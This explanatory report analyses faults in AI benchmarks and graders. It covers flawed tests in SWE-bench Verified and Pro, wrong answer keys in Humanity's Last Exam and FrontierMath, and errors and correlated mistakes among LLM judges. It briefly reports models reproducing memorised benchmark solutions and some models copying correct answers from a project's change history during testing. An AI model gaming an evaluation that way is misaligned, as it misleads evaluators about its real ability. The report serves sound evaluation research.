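Progress on the cleaned benchmark later slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

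| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| All faulty tasks | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

Narrow tests require one particular implementation. In a task from the Python tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the task description. A correct patch that uses another name fails with an import error. Wide tests check for behavior that isn't in the description. One task from the mathematics library sympy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. OpenAI saw models fix the described bug but fail the tests for the other two.

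The original human-written patches could not reveal such faults, because the developers wrote the tests to fit them.

If no sound answer to the 82 faulty tasks receives credit, the ceiling is 1 − 0.164 = 83.6%. This assumes that the tests for the other 418 tasks accept every correct solution. Nobody audited 362 of those. Each has at least one solution that passes, since o3 solved them consistently, but the tests could still reject other correct solutions, which would lower the ceiling further. The ceiling could also be higher, because some sound answers to the faulty tasks might pass. OpenAI describes these tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a developer could sometimes guess a required name from the project's conventions. If 24% of sound answers to the faulty tasks received credit (g = 0.24), the ceiling would be about 87.5%.

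In a side check of failed patches for 27 problems, METR found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one, which suggests a much smaller loss. That is 3.7% of the problems, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 19%, so chance alone cannot explain the difference from OpenAI's 59.4%.

But OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, while METR looked for correct patches that had actually failed. METR's number depends heavily on the model. Suppose a model solves half of the 418 sound tasks and none of the faulty ones. Then only 28% of its failures are on faulty tasks, and some of those patches may be wrong anyway. If it solves 98% of the sound tasks, 91% of its failures are on faulty ones. METR's study included models as old as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so many of the failures it checked were probably genuine. It also covered only three projects, which did not include pylint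 or sympy. These differences may not explain the whole gap, and checking recent models' failed patches would help show whether they do.

### Why a score above the ceiling is suspicious

A model that solves every sound task on SWE-bench Verified scores 83.6%. A score of 90% would therefore require it to pass at least

(90 − 83.6) / 16.4 = 39%

of the faulty tasks too. If passing them depends on details missing from the description, the model must have guessed those details or seen them before.

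The tasks come from public code, which AI developers commonly train on, and OpenAI found evidence that models had memorized it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

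OpenAI also had GPT-5 try to get three models to reproduce memorised material over 15 turns of conversation. GPT-5 had the solutions, so a separate judge checked that it had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced much of the description and the original patch, down to the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another patch word for word. These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

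Memorised solutions can raise a score without pushing it above the ceiling. If all 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved are among the 82 faulty ones, it scored 6.2 points higher than a model with the same ability on the sound tasks that had never seen the code. The top score of 80.9% in February 2026 was consistent with the estimated ceiling, but memorisation may still have raised it.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

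In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken.

An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each project's files, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task from its description, tests and original patch before looking at the automated analysis.

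| | AI agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Tasks with mainly low-coverage tests, as a share of all 731 | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The engineers' judgements overlapped with 74% of the fault categories the agents had assigned. The engineers were also more likely to find several faults in one task. Most of the difference between the two totals comes from low-coverage tests, which check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. Without that category, the agents flagged 23.3% of tasks and the engineers 24.7%. The agents and engineers therefore largely agreed on how many tasks were too strict, vague or misleading, but the agents found fewer that were too lenient.

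Low-coverage tests matter for the ceiling because they don't lower it. A correct solution passes them, and so do some wrong ones, which raises the floor instead. Subtracting all the broken tasks would put the ceiling at 66% to 73%, but leaving the lenient ones in puts it at 75% to 77%. (Both ranges assume that no correct solution to the other broken tasks passes.)

The best models scored 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. That is still 4 to 5 points above the higher estimate, so the best model must have passed at least 15% to 20% of the tasks in the remaining fault categories. Lucky guesses or sensible inferences from the surrounding code could explain a rate that low, but models may also have copied answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had dropped the benchmark in mid-June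 because some models copied the correct solution from the project's history of changes. Looking up an answer during the test raises the score just as remembering it from training does.

Replacing the benchmark also changed the firm's ranking of coding agents. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. After the replacement, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The new test may have suited Codex better, so we can't tell how much of the change came from faulty tasks.

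OpenAI has an incentive to attribute its models' failures to flaws in the benchmark. However, according to both audits, high scores can also overstate ability, which applies to OpenAI's own models too.

### Re-cleaned question sets

The same faults affect older question-and-answer benchmarks. Vendrow and colleagues built "platinum" versions of 15 of these, meant to let a perfect system score 100%. They gave the questions to several leading models, inspected every question that any model got wrong, corrected the faulty answer keys and removed the badly written questions.

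Their counts show how misleading it can be to treat every faulty question as a lost point. The paper also gives the models' average number of errors before and after cleaning. The difference is roughly the number of points they lost because of the faults, and the last three columns below are calculated from it.

| Question set | Faulty questions in the sample | Ceiling if g = 0 | Points actually lost to faults | Share of faulty questions credited | Ceiling at that share |
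|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27 of 300 | 91.0% | 1.6 | 82% | 98.4% |
| SVAMP | 30 of 300 | 90.0% | 4.8 | 52% | 95.2% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 90 of 250 | 64.0% | 18.5 | 49% | 81.5% |

On GSM8K, models received credit for about four in five faulty questions. Many of these questions presumably have an obvious intended reading despite the flaw, and some may have been in the models' training data. The overly narrow coding tests depend on details that are much harder to guess, so g should be lower there.

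SQuAD 2.0 lost the most because its questions are often open-ended, and its writers deliberately added questions that the passage doesn't answer. One such question asks what "isn't" the gender income inequality in Bahrain, because someone replaced "is" with "isn't" in a sensible question.

Cleaning a benchmark can also uncover real failures. Researchers often miss these because they regard a benchmark as solved once scores reach about 95% and attribute the remaining errors to bad questions. About half of the models' errors on GSM8K remained after cleaning, as did 90% on the Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to. Even the best model in the study, OpenAI's o1, made mistakes on five of the 15 cleaned benchmarks.

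When several models are close to the ceiling, faulty questions can determine their ranking. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after researchers revised a benchmark.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult expert questions, and its selection process probably increased the share of wrong keys. The instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) told reviewers to discard any exact-match question that a model had answered correctly. This filter removes sound questions that a model can answer but keeps nearly every question with a wrong key, because a model that answers one of those correctly is marked wrong.

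Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and that the models used for filtering can correctly answer 80% of all submissions. Of every 100 submissions, filtering leaves 19 of the 95 questions with correct keys and all 5 with wrong keys. This raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 5/24, or 21%. If the models could answer 95% of the questions, the share would rise to 51%, so better filtering models make the problem worse.

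Human review could have caught many of these errors, but reviewers were told to expect only three to five minutes of work per question. They had to check that the answer made sense as a possible response, but they didn't have to solve questions that would take longer than five minutes.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and models to check all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged and revised 1,143. They marked the other 689 as uncertain because the available experts could not establish whether the question and answer were valid. Some of the revised questions only needed a corrected explanation, so not all 1,143 had wrong answer keys.

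One wrong key concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the second model would accept the draft if both models were the same. In theory the rate is exactly 1, but the key gave a rate below 1 on the grounds that graphics chips introduce small numerical differences.

The team then tested models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions. The middle columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer had changed.

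| Model | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected | All questions, original | All questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8.3% | 43.1% | 19.9% | 29.0% |

These figures give estimates of both d and g. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall, so the changed questions must make up about 26% of the total. Scores from most of the other models imply nearly the same share. On those questions, the original scores were between 17% and 40% of the corrected ones, which can serve as a range for g. The ceiling on the original benchmark would then be about 78% to 84%, or lower if many of the uncertain questions are also faulty.

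The corrections made little difference to the ranking, although they reduced Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7 points to 5.

The corrected questions were easier than the others for weaker models. Grok scored 43% on them and, by the same arithmetic, about 24% on the rest. The makers' filter could explain this, because questions with wrong keys could pass it without being difficult. Another possible explanation is that the experts used model-generated answers as evidence when they revised the questions. If those answers influenced the new keys, models would tend to agree with them. Zhai and colleagues left the final decisions to experts, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. The study came from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but the one Qwen model in its results table gained about as much as the others.

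Zhai and colleagues also cite a July 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The two audits used different methods and categories, so their similar figures, 30% and 26%, may be partly coincidental.

### The revision of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest group, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. Models submit a short program that returns their answer, usually a number or a formula, which is checked automatically rather than by an LLM judge.

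Epoch AI had already corrected individual faults. According to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch found in January 2026 that its grader had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem. Because the tier has 48 private problems, this error lowered the score of each of the five affected models by about 2 percentage points. Epoch also corrected the wording of a second problem and reran that problem only for models that had scored above 10%.

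In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a larger, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human review did not reduce that share. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the June version corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the set. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If a perfect solver had lost credit on all 19, the old Tier 4 ceiling would have been 62%.

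In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public, which leaves 41 for the test, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers. Claude Fable 5 had scored 90.2%, or 37 of 41. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

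These scores are evidence about the answer keys as well as the models. Nobody would guess a FrontierMath answer like 281718171540, so when a model independently arrives at such a number, the key is very likely to be correct. The same reasoning can expose an error. 281718171540 was the correct answer to a public problem as worded, and several models had found it before Epoch noticed that the wording was wrong.

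This argument holds only if the model reached its answer independently of the answer key. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so a match by an OpenAI model is weaker evidence than a match by another company's model. However, Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, found that Astra's method was close to his own, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

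### The bias of auditing only failures

Most of these audits focused on items that models had failed. This saves a lot of work but gives a biased picture of the benchmark.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 40 of which have wrong answer keys. On 30 of those, it gives the correct answer and loses the point. On the other 10, it gives the same wrong answer as the key and gains a point. It also misses 70 of the 960 questions with correct keys, so its score is 90%.

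| | Faulty keys found | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0 | 90% |
| Audit of the 100 apparent failures | 30 | 93% |
| Audit of all 1,000 questions | 40 | 92% |

Auditing only the failures finds too few faults and makes the model look better than it is, because corrections can only raise the score. The share of faulty questions among those audited can also be much higher than in the whole benchmark. Here it was 30%, compared with a true share of 4%. Similarly, the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified refers to 138 difficult tasks, not all 500.

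Using more models reduces the selection effect but doesn't remove it. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions that at least one model got wrong, so they would have missed an ambiguous question that every model read the way the key's author did. They describe their counts as lower bounds for this reason. The filter for SWE-bench Pro left 445 tasks without detailed review, so those totals are probably too low as well.

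Model failures are still a useful guide to faulty questions. The developers who screened SWE-bench in 2024 did not select tasks by model performance, and they approved at least 82 faulty tasks out of 500. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a more systematic approach that uses statistics on many models' responses to flag questions with unusual patterns. A language model reviews the flagged questions before people do. On nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions that this process ranked as most suspicious were flawed.

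Some signs of a faulty question don't depend on whether a model's answer matched the key. Zhai and colleagues found that models' stated confidence rose by 2 to 11 points on average after experts repaired faulty questions. Low confidence could therefore help find unclear questions that models happen to get right, although clear but difficult questions would probably lower confidence too.

The simplest remedy is to also audit a random sample of the items that models passed. If reviewers checked 50 of the 362 unaudited tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found no faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of those tasks, or at most about 21, were faulty. The ceiling would then be at least roughly 79%, even if every correct solution to a faulty task failed.

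## What happens when the graded model is more capable than the judge?

A judge with a reference answer can grade solutions it couldn't have produced. This is harder when the graded model is more capable, because the model gives correct answers in forms that a weak judge doesn't recognise, and its answers are sometimes better than the reference.

### How a better system gets a lower score

In the worst case, a judge has no reference and grades against its own answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can completely reverse the ranking of the systems it grades. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Systems A and B both get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15. On those 20 questions, the judge accepts every wrong answer and rejects every correct one. It therefore gives A 95 and B 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95.

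| | True accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 85% | 80 | 15 | 95% |
| System B | 95% | 80 | 5 | 85% |

The proof assumes that each question has two possible answers and that the systems are right wherever the judge is right. With more options, two models can be wrong in different ways, which weakens the effect. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of MMLU's multiple-choice questions correctly. Using its answers as the key changed the ranking of ten leading models from mid-2024 a lot but did not reverse it.

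A correct reference answer prevents this reversal, but the judge still has to compare the candidate answer with it.

### The two judges of Omni-MATH-2

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems with its own judge, Omni-Judge, an inexpensive open model trained to compare a final answer with the reference. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had a mathematician read every problem twice for *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*. The mathematician edited 647 problems, for example to repair formulas or restore missing information, and tagged 247 as unsuitable for exact-answer grading. The revised set is called Omni-MATH-2.

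Five leading models then answered the other 4,181 problems. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, both graded these answers. The last two columns give Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's, in percentage points.

| Model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini | Difference, easiest quarter | Difference, hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.99% | 86.87% | −1.5 | +3.9 |
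| GPT-5 | 83.47% | 84.53% | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.43% | 89.93% | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.45% | 82.95% | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.93% | 79.29% | −2.5 | −6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro came third with one judge and first with the other. Ballon and colleagues report that the judges' disagreement grew with difficulty for all five models. The differences between the judges' scores show this clearly for Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude. For GPT-5, the difference is 2.3 points on both the easiest and the hardest problems, and only which judge scored it higher changes.

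These are net differences, so they can be small even when the judges often disagree. GPT-5's two scores are only about one point apart, but the judges disagreed on 338 of its answers, or 8.1%. Omni-Judge therefore rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

Two mathematicians reviewed 100 of the 338 disagreements. In 14 of them, the problem or its reference answer was faulty. Of the others, 84 have a clear verdict in the published counts, and Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of those (96.4%), mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. The 96.4% covers only cases where the two judges disagreed. Scaling the review's results up to all 338 disagreements suggests that Omni-Judge misgraded about 6.5% of GPT-5's answers, plus any that both judges got wrong in the same way.

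The review also covered only GPT-5, whose score hardly depended on the judge. Nobody checked why Gemini lost 6.5 points. One possible cause is length. Omni-Judge ran with a limit of 4,096 tokens for everything it read and wrote, and some models' solutions to hard problems may be too long to fit.

GPT-5 mini is probably weaker at mathematics than several of the models it graded, yet it was clearly at fault in only three of the reviewed disagreements. Despite the paper's title, the results therefore don't show that a judge has to be smarter than the model it grades.

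### An equivalence that Omni-Judge missed

One problem, from a Chinese team selection test, takes the numbers 1 to n in some order, a₁ to aₙ. For each position i, it takes the smaller of aᵢ and 2i − 1, and it asks for the lowest possible total. The reference answer is

Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1), for i from 1 to n.

GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. Omni-Judge rejected this because the answer contains a rounding function and the reference doesn't.

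For n = 4, the reference gives 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7. GPT-5's formula gives 20/3, which rounds up to 7. To show that they always match, note that 2i − 1 is the smaller term, or equal, as long as i is at most (n + 2)/3. Let m be the whole-number part of (n + 2)/3. The first m terms are then the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, which add up to m². The remaining terms count down from n − m to 1, so the total is

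m² + (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2.

If n = 3t, then m = t and the total is t² + t(2t + 1) = 3t² + t, which equals n(n + 1)/3. If n = 3t + 2, the two are also equal. If n = 3t + 1, the total is 3t² + 3t + 1, which is 1/3 more than n(n + 1)/3, so rounding n(n + 1)/3 up gives the total.

GPT-5 used 5,504 reasoning tokens to solve the problem, but checking its answer takes a few lines of algebra. GPT-5 mini did the check and accepted the answer. Omni-Judge also failed at much simpler comparisons. It rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the reference was 1/2 + √93/6.

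### Questions that can't be answered as written

Of the 247 tagged problems, 61 originally came with an image, and most of these images were missing. One problem asks for "the perimeter of the figure shown if x=3" but includes no figure. GPT-5 replied that it needed the diagram, and Omni-Judge marked that reply wrong because the reference answer is 23.

GPT-5 pointed out missing information in 28 of the 61 cases, and a manual check confirmed that it was right each time. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them wrong. Being more capable than Omni-Judge didn't help GPT-5 mini, because the grading scheme didn't allow credit for recognising that a problem can't be solved. Under that scheme, a model that guessed the reference answer would have scored higher than one that asked for the missing information.

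Another 54 problems ask for an estimate and award points for coming close. One asks how many whole numbers up to a million are "almost-square", meaning that they are the product of two nearly equal factors. The exact answer is 130,348, and GPT-5's estimate was 143,498. Under the contest's rule, that earns

25 − 65 × 13,150 / 130,348 = 18.4 points out of 25.

Omni-Judge gave it no credit. If a perfect system lost credit on all 247 tagged problems, the original benchmark's ceiling would be 94.4%, even if the judge graded every other problem correctly.

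### When the model corrects the key

Another problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs, (1, 2), (1, 3) and their reversals, but GPT-5 found an infinite family. The reference is incomplete because it omits pairs such as (9, 2), for which mn − 1 = 17 divides m² + n² = 85. GPT-5 mini was instructed to treat the reference as correct, so it rejected GPT-5's better answer. Omni-Judge accepted it, but only because the four listed pairs belong to the family.

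The same thing has happened with the work of specialists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to get several of them wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

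With 50 problems, each wrong reference solution lowers a correct system's score by two percentage points. The experts had seen Astra's answers before correcting their own, and this could have influenced them. But specialists can check these calculations step by step, and the answers are hard to guess, as in FrontierMath.

Chandra and colleagues avoided using an LLM judge by giving values for the quantities in each problem and asking for a number. A physics formula can take many equivalent forms, and comparing them would have introduced another source of error. For example, one question about how fast hypothetical particles called axions turn into light specifies the particle's mass and speed and the properties of the material. A check after the final runs still found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so the key had to allow for more than one answer.

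### Judges trained on older models' answers

A judge may also do worse on new models because their answers differ from those it learned from. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three small and mid-sized open models to pick the correct solution from a pair. The training solutions came from models that solved 17% to 26% of olympiad-style problems. All three judges did worse, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, on solutions from models that solved 42% to 50% of the problems, and this held for each of three training methods.

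Training judges on the stronger models' solutions instead raised their accuracy on those solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so unfamiliarity with them explains part of the drop. The stronger models' mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot.

Validation on human answers may not carry over to model answers either. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, applied Calderon and colleagues' test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator. GPT-5.4 mini passed on human-written solutions, with a winning rate of 0.60, and failed on model-written ones, with a winning rate of 0. The study had too few reviewers to establish the difference statistically.

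### Do several judges help?

If judges made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would correct most of them. In practice, judges tend to be wrong on the same answers. A standard formula converts k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 2.6.

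The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, whereas a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The judges are fairly old models, and people disagree on many of the items, so some of the "errors" are probably defensible.

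The panel did beat the average judge by about 4.5 points. Finding the best judge requires labelled answers, and without them a panel is safer than one judge chosen at random.

Newer judges make fewer mistakes, but more of the mistakes they make are the same as other judges'. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better response in each of 400 pairs.

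| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Using judges from three different companies did not make their errors independent. Adding weak judges to strong ones raised the number of effective votes, but on the first dataset the larger panel was less accurate than the three strongest judges alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the larger panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%).

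Shared errors also distort significance tests. If ten judges each grade 100 pairs, treating the 1,000 votes as independent makes the result look much more certain than it is. In the study's worst case, that mistake turned a non-significant difference into a significant one in 28% of simulated comparisons. Treating each pair, rather than each vote, as one observation avoids this problem.

Judges of different designs can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three ordinary LLM judges with Jev, a model that only assigns probabilities to the permitted grades and writes no text. On Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of human ratings, the LLM judges gave the same wrong grade in 96.0% of cases, against 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so in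 94.8%.

Human disagreement explains some of this overlap. Of the 72 confident errors on answers with several raters, 62 were on answers where the raters disagreed with one another, so the label was debatable.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tried using Jev first and passing its uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge. On most of the nine datasets, this combination could match the best LLM judge for less than half the cost. With the cheaper LLM judges as backup, it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when they chose the uncertainty cut-off in hindsight. Majority votes were never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

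Asking one judge several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that the smallest Qwen3 model chose the better of two responses 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

A panel is therefore most useful against errors that only one judge makes, such as favouring its own company's models. It cannot correct a wrong reference answer given to every judge, or credit a response that the instructions don't allow for. Disagreements within a panel show where to look for faults, and 14 of the 100 disagreements in Ballon and colleagues' study involved faulty items. Unanimous verdicts also need some checking, since nearly one in ten in Kohli's main test was wrong.

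### How much a new judge changes the scores

On tasks with clear answers, replacing one capable judge with another often makes little difference. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded nine models' answers after GPT-5.4 had graded them. The judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score changed by more than 0.22 points. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test of web-browsing agents with short reference answers, found that switching judges changed scores by at most 0.80 points.

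Small changes in score can still reorder systems that are close together. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI for robots handles risks, two newer judges regraded answers that GPT-5 had scored. No score moved by more than 1.5 points, but one judge changed the order of three models that had been within 1.9 points of each other.

More open-ended tasks give the judge more discretion. *ProactBench* (2026) tests whether models offer useful help that the user didn't ask for. On a sample of 50 dialogues, GPT-5.4 as judge ranked GPT-5.5 first, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 ranked Qwen3.5-397B first. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored between 59.6% and 69.2% on problems from Humanity's Last Exam, depending on the judge, though it stayed ahead of the other two models with every judge. The range reflects more than grading, because the models could also ask the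 judge questions while they worked.

A newer or larger judge isn't always better. On one of Yang and colleagues' datasets, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 was right 76.9% of the time, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version was right 77.9% of the time.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new judge on a fixed set of answers before using it. If the judge can't distinguish good answers from bad ones, it shouldn't be used. If it ranks the answers in a different order than the old judge did, the old results need regrading. A numerical adjustment is enough only if all the scores have shifted together.

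### A fallback rule worth 22 points

Some score changes come from the code around the judge. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two responses was better, and accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points. But when the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for response A, and it kept no record of how often that happened. Part of the improvement may therefore come from replacing these default votes with the judges' actual verdicts.

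*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) measured the effect of such a rule in multiple-choice benchmarks, which use simple scoring programs instead of LLM judges. One of these benchmarks, MMAD, has questions about defects in photographs of industrial parts. If a reply doesn't contain a readable option letter, the program picks the option spelled most like the reply, even if the resemblance is slight. One model replied "The object is a nail" to a yes-or-no question and got credit for "Yes".

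| Model | Unreadable replies count as wrong | Program picks the most similar option |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 44.4% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 52.2% | 74.1% |

The other three models always gave a readable letter, so the rule didn't affect their scores. None of the benchmark papers in the study reports how many points its fallback rule contributes.

Neither rule in the table is accurate. People checked 110 unreadable replies and found that only 23% committed to an option, but the similarity rule marked 72% as correct. The other rule, which counts every unreadable reply as wrong, is too harsh because 17% gave the correct answer in words.

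More capable models avoid this problem but can run into another. A reasoning version of Qwen3-VL 8B always gave a readable letter, but it often repeated the list of options before answering. It scores 78.4% with the eleven of MMAD's thirteen scoring scripts that use the last letter in the reply, and 68.9% with the two that use the first.

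## What is lost when a judge penalises correct content?

When a judge rejects a correct answer, a benchmark score drops slightly, but the same mistake can do more harm elsewhere. A programmer may look for a bug that doesn't exist, or a model in training may learn to avoid a correct solution. A more lenient judge makes fewer of these mistakes but accepts more wrong content, so whoever sets up the judge has to decide which error matters more.

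### Moving the threshold

Suppose a judge rates how likely each answer is to be correct and rejects those below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more wrong answers, so the recall of penalties rises. But the judge rated the newly rejected answers as more likely to be correct than the ones it already rejected, so a smaller share of the new rejections are deserved and precision falls. A stricter prompt, such as one that tells the judge to reject any answer with a missing detail, usually has the same effect.

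The next table uses invented settings for one judge. It grades 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct.

| Setting | Sensitivity (q1) | Specificity (q0) | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Precision of penalties | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 99% | 70% | 70 | 9 | 89% | 92.1% |
| Middle | 95% | 90% | 90 | 45 | 67% | 86.5% |
| Strict | 85% | 97% | 97 | 135 | 42% | 76.8% |

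Going from the middle setting to the strict one catches 7 more wrong answers and rejects 90 more correct ones. Only 7% of the additional penalties are deserved, even though the overall precision is 42%.

### Better systems make penalties less reliable

As the legal judge showed, precision also falls when the judge stays the same and the graded system improves. Deserved penalties make up q0(1 − θ) of all answers and mistaken ones (1 − q1)θ, so

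precision = q0(1 − θ) / [q0(1 − θ) + (1 − q1)θ].

For the middle setting (q1 = 0.95, q0 = 0.90), this gives the following results per 1,000 answers.

| True accuracy | Deserved penalties | Mistaken penalties | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 80% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 90% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 95% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 99% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

The judge catches 90% of wrong answers in every row, but for a system that is right 95% of the time, about half of the apparent failures are the judge's mistakes. Keeping precision at 90% for that system would require a sensitivity of about 99.5%, which means cutting false rejections to a tenth. Rechecking the rejected answers may be easier, since only about 92 in every 1,000 answers are rejected.

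The formula assumes that the judge's error rates stay constant, but in practice they can rise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic graders used in training, describes one grader that worked without reference answers. Its specificity fell from 68% to 17% as the models it graded became stronger. It wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter.

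### Strict and lenient judges

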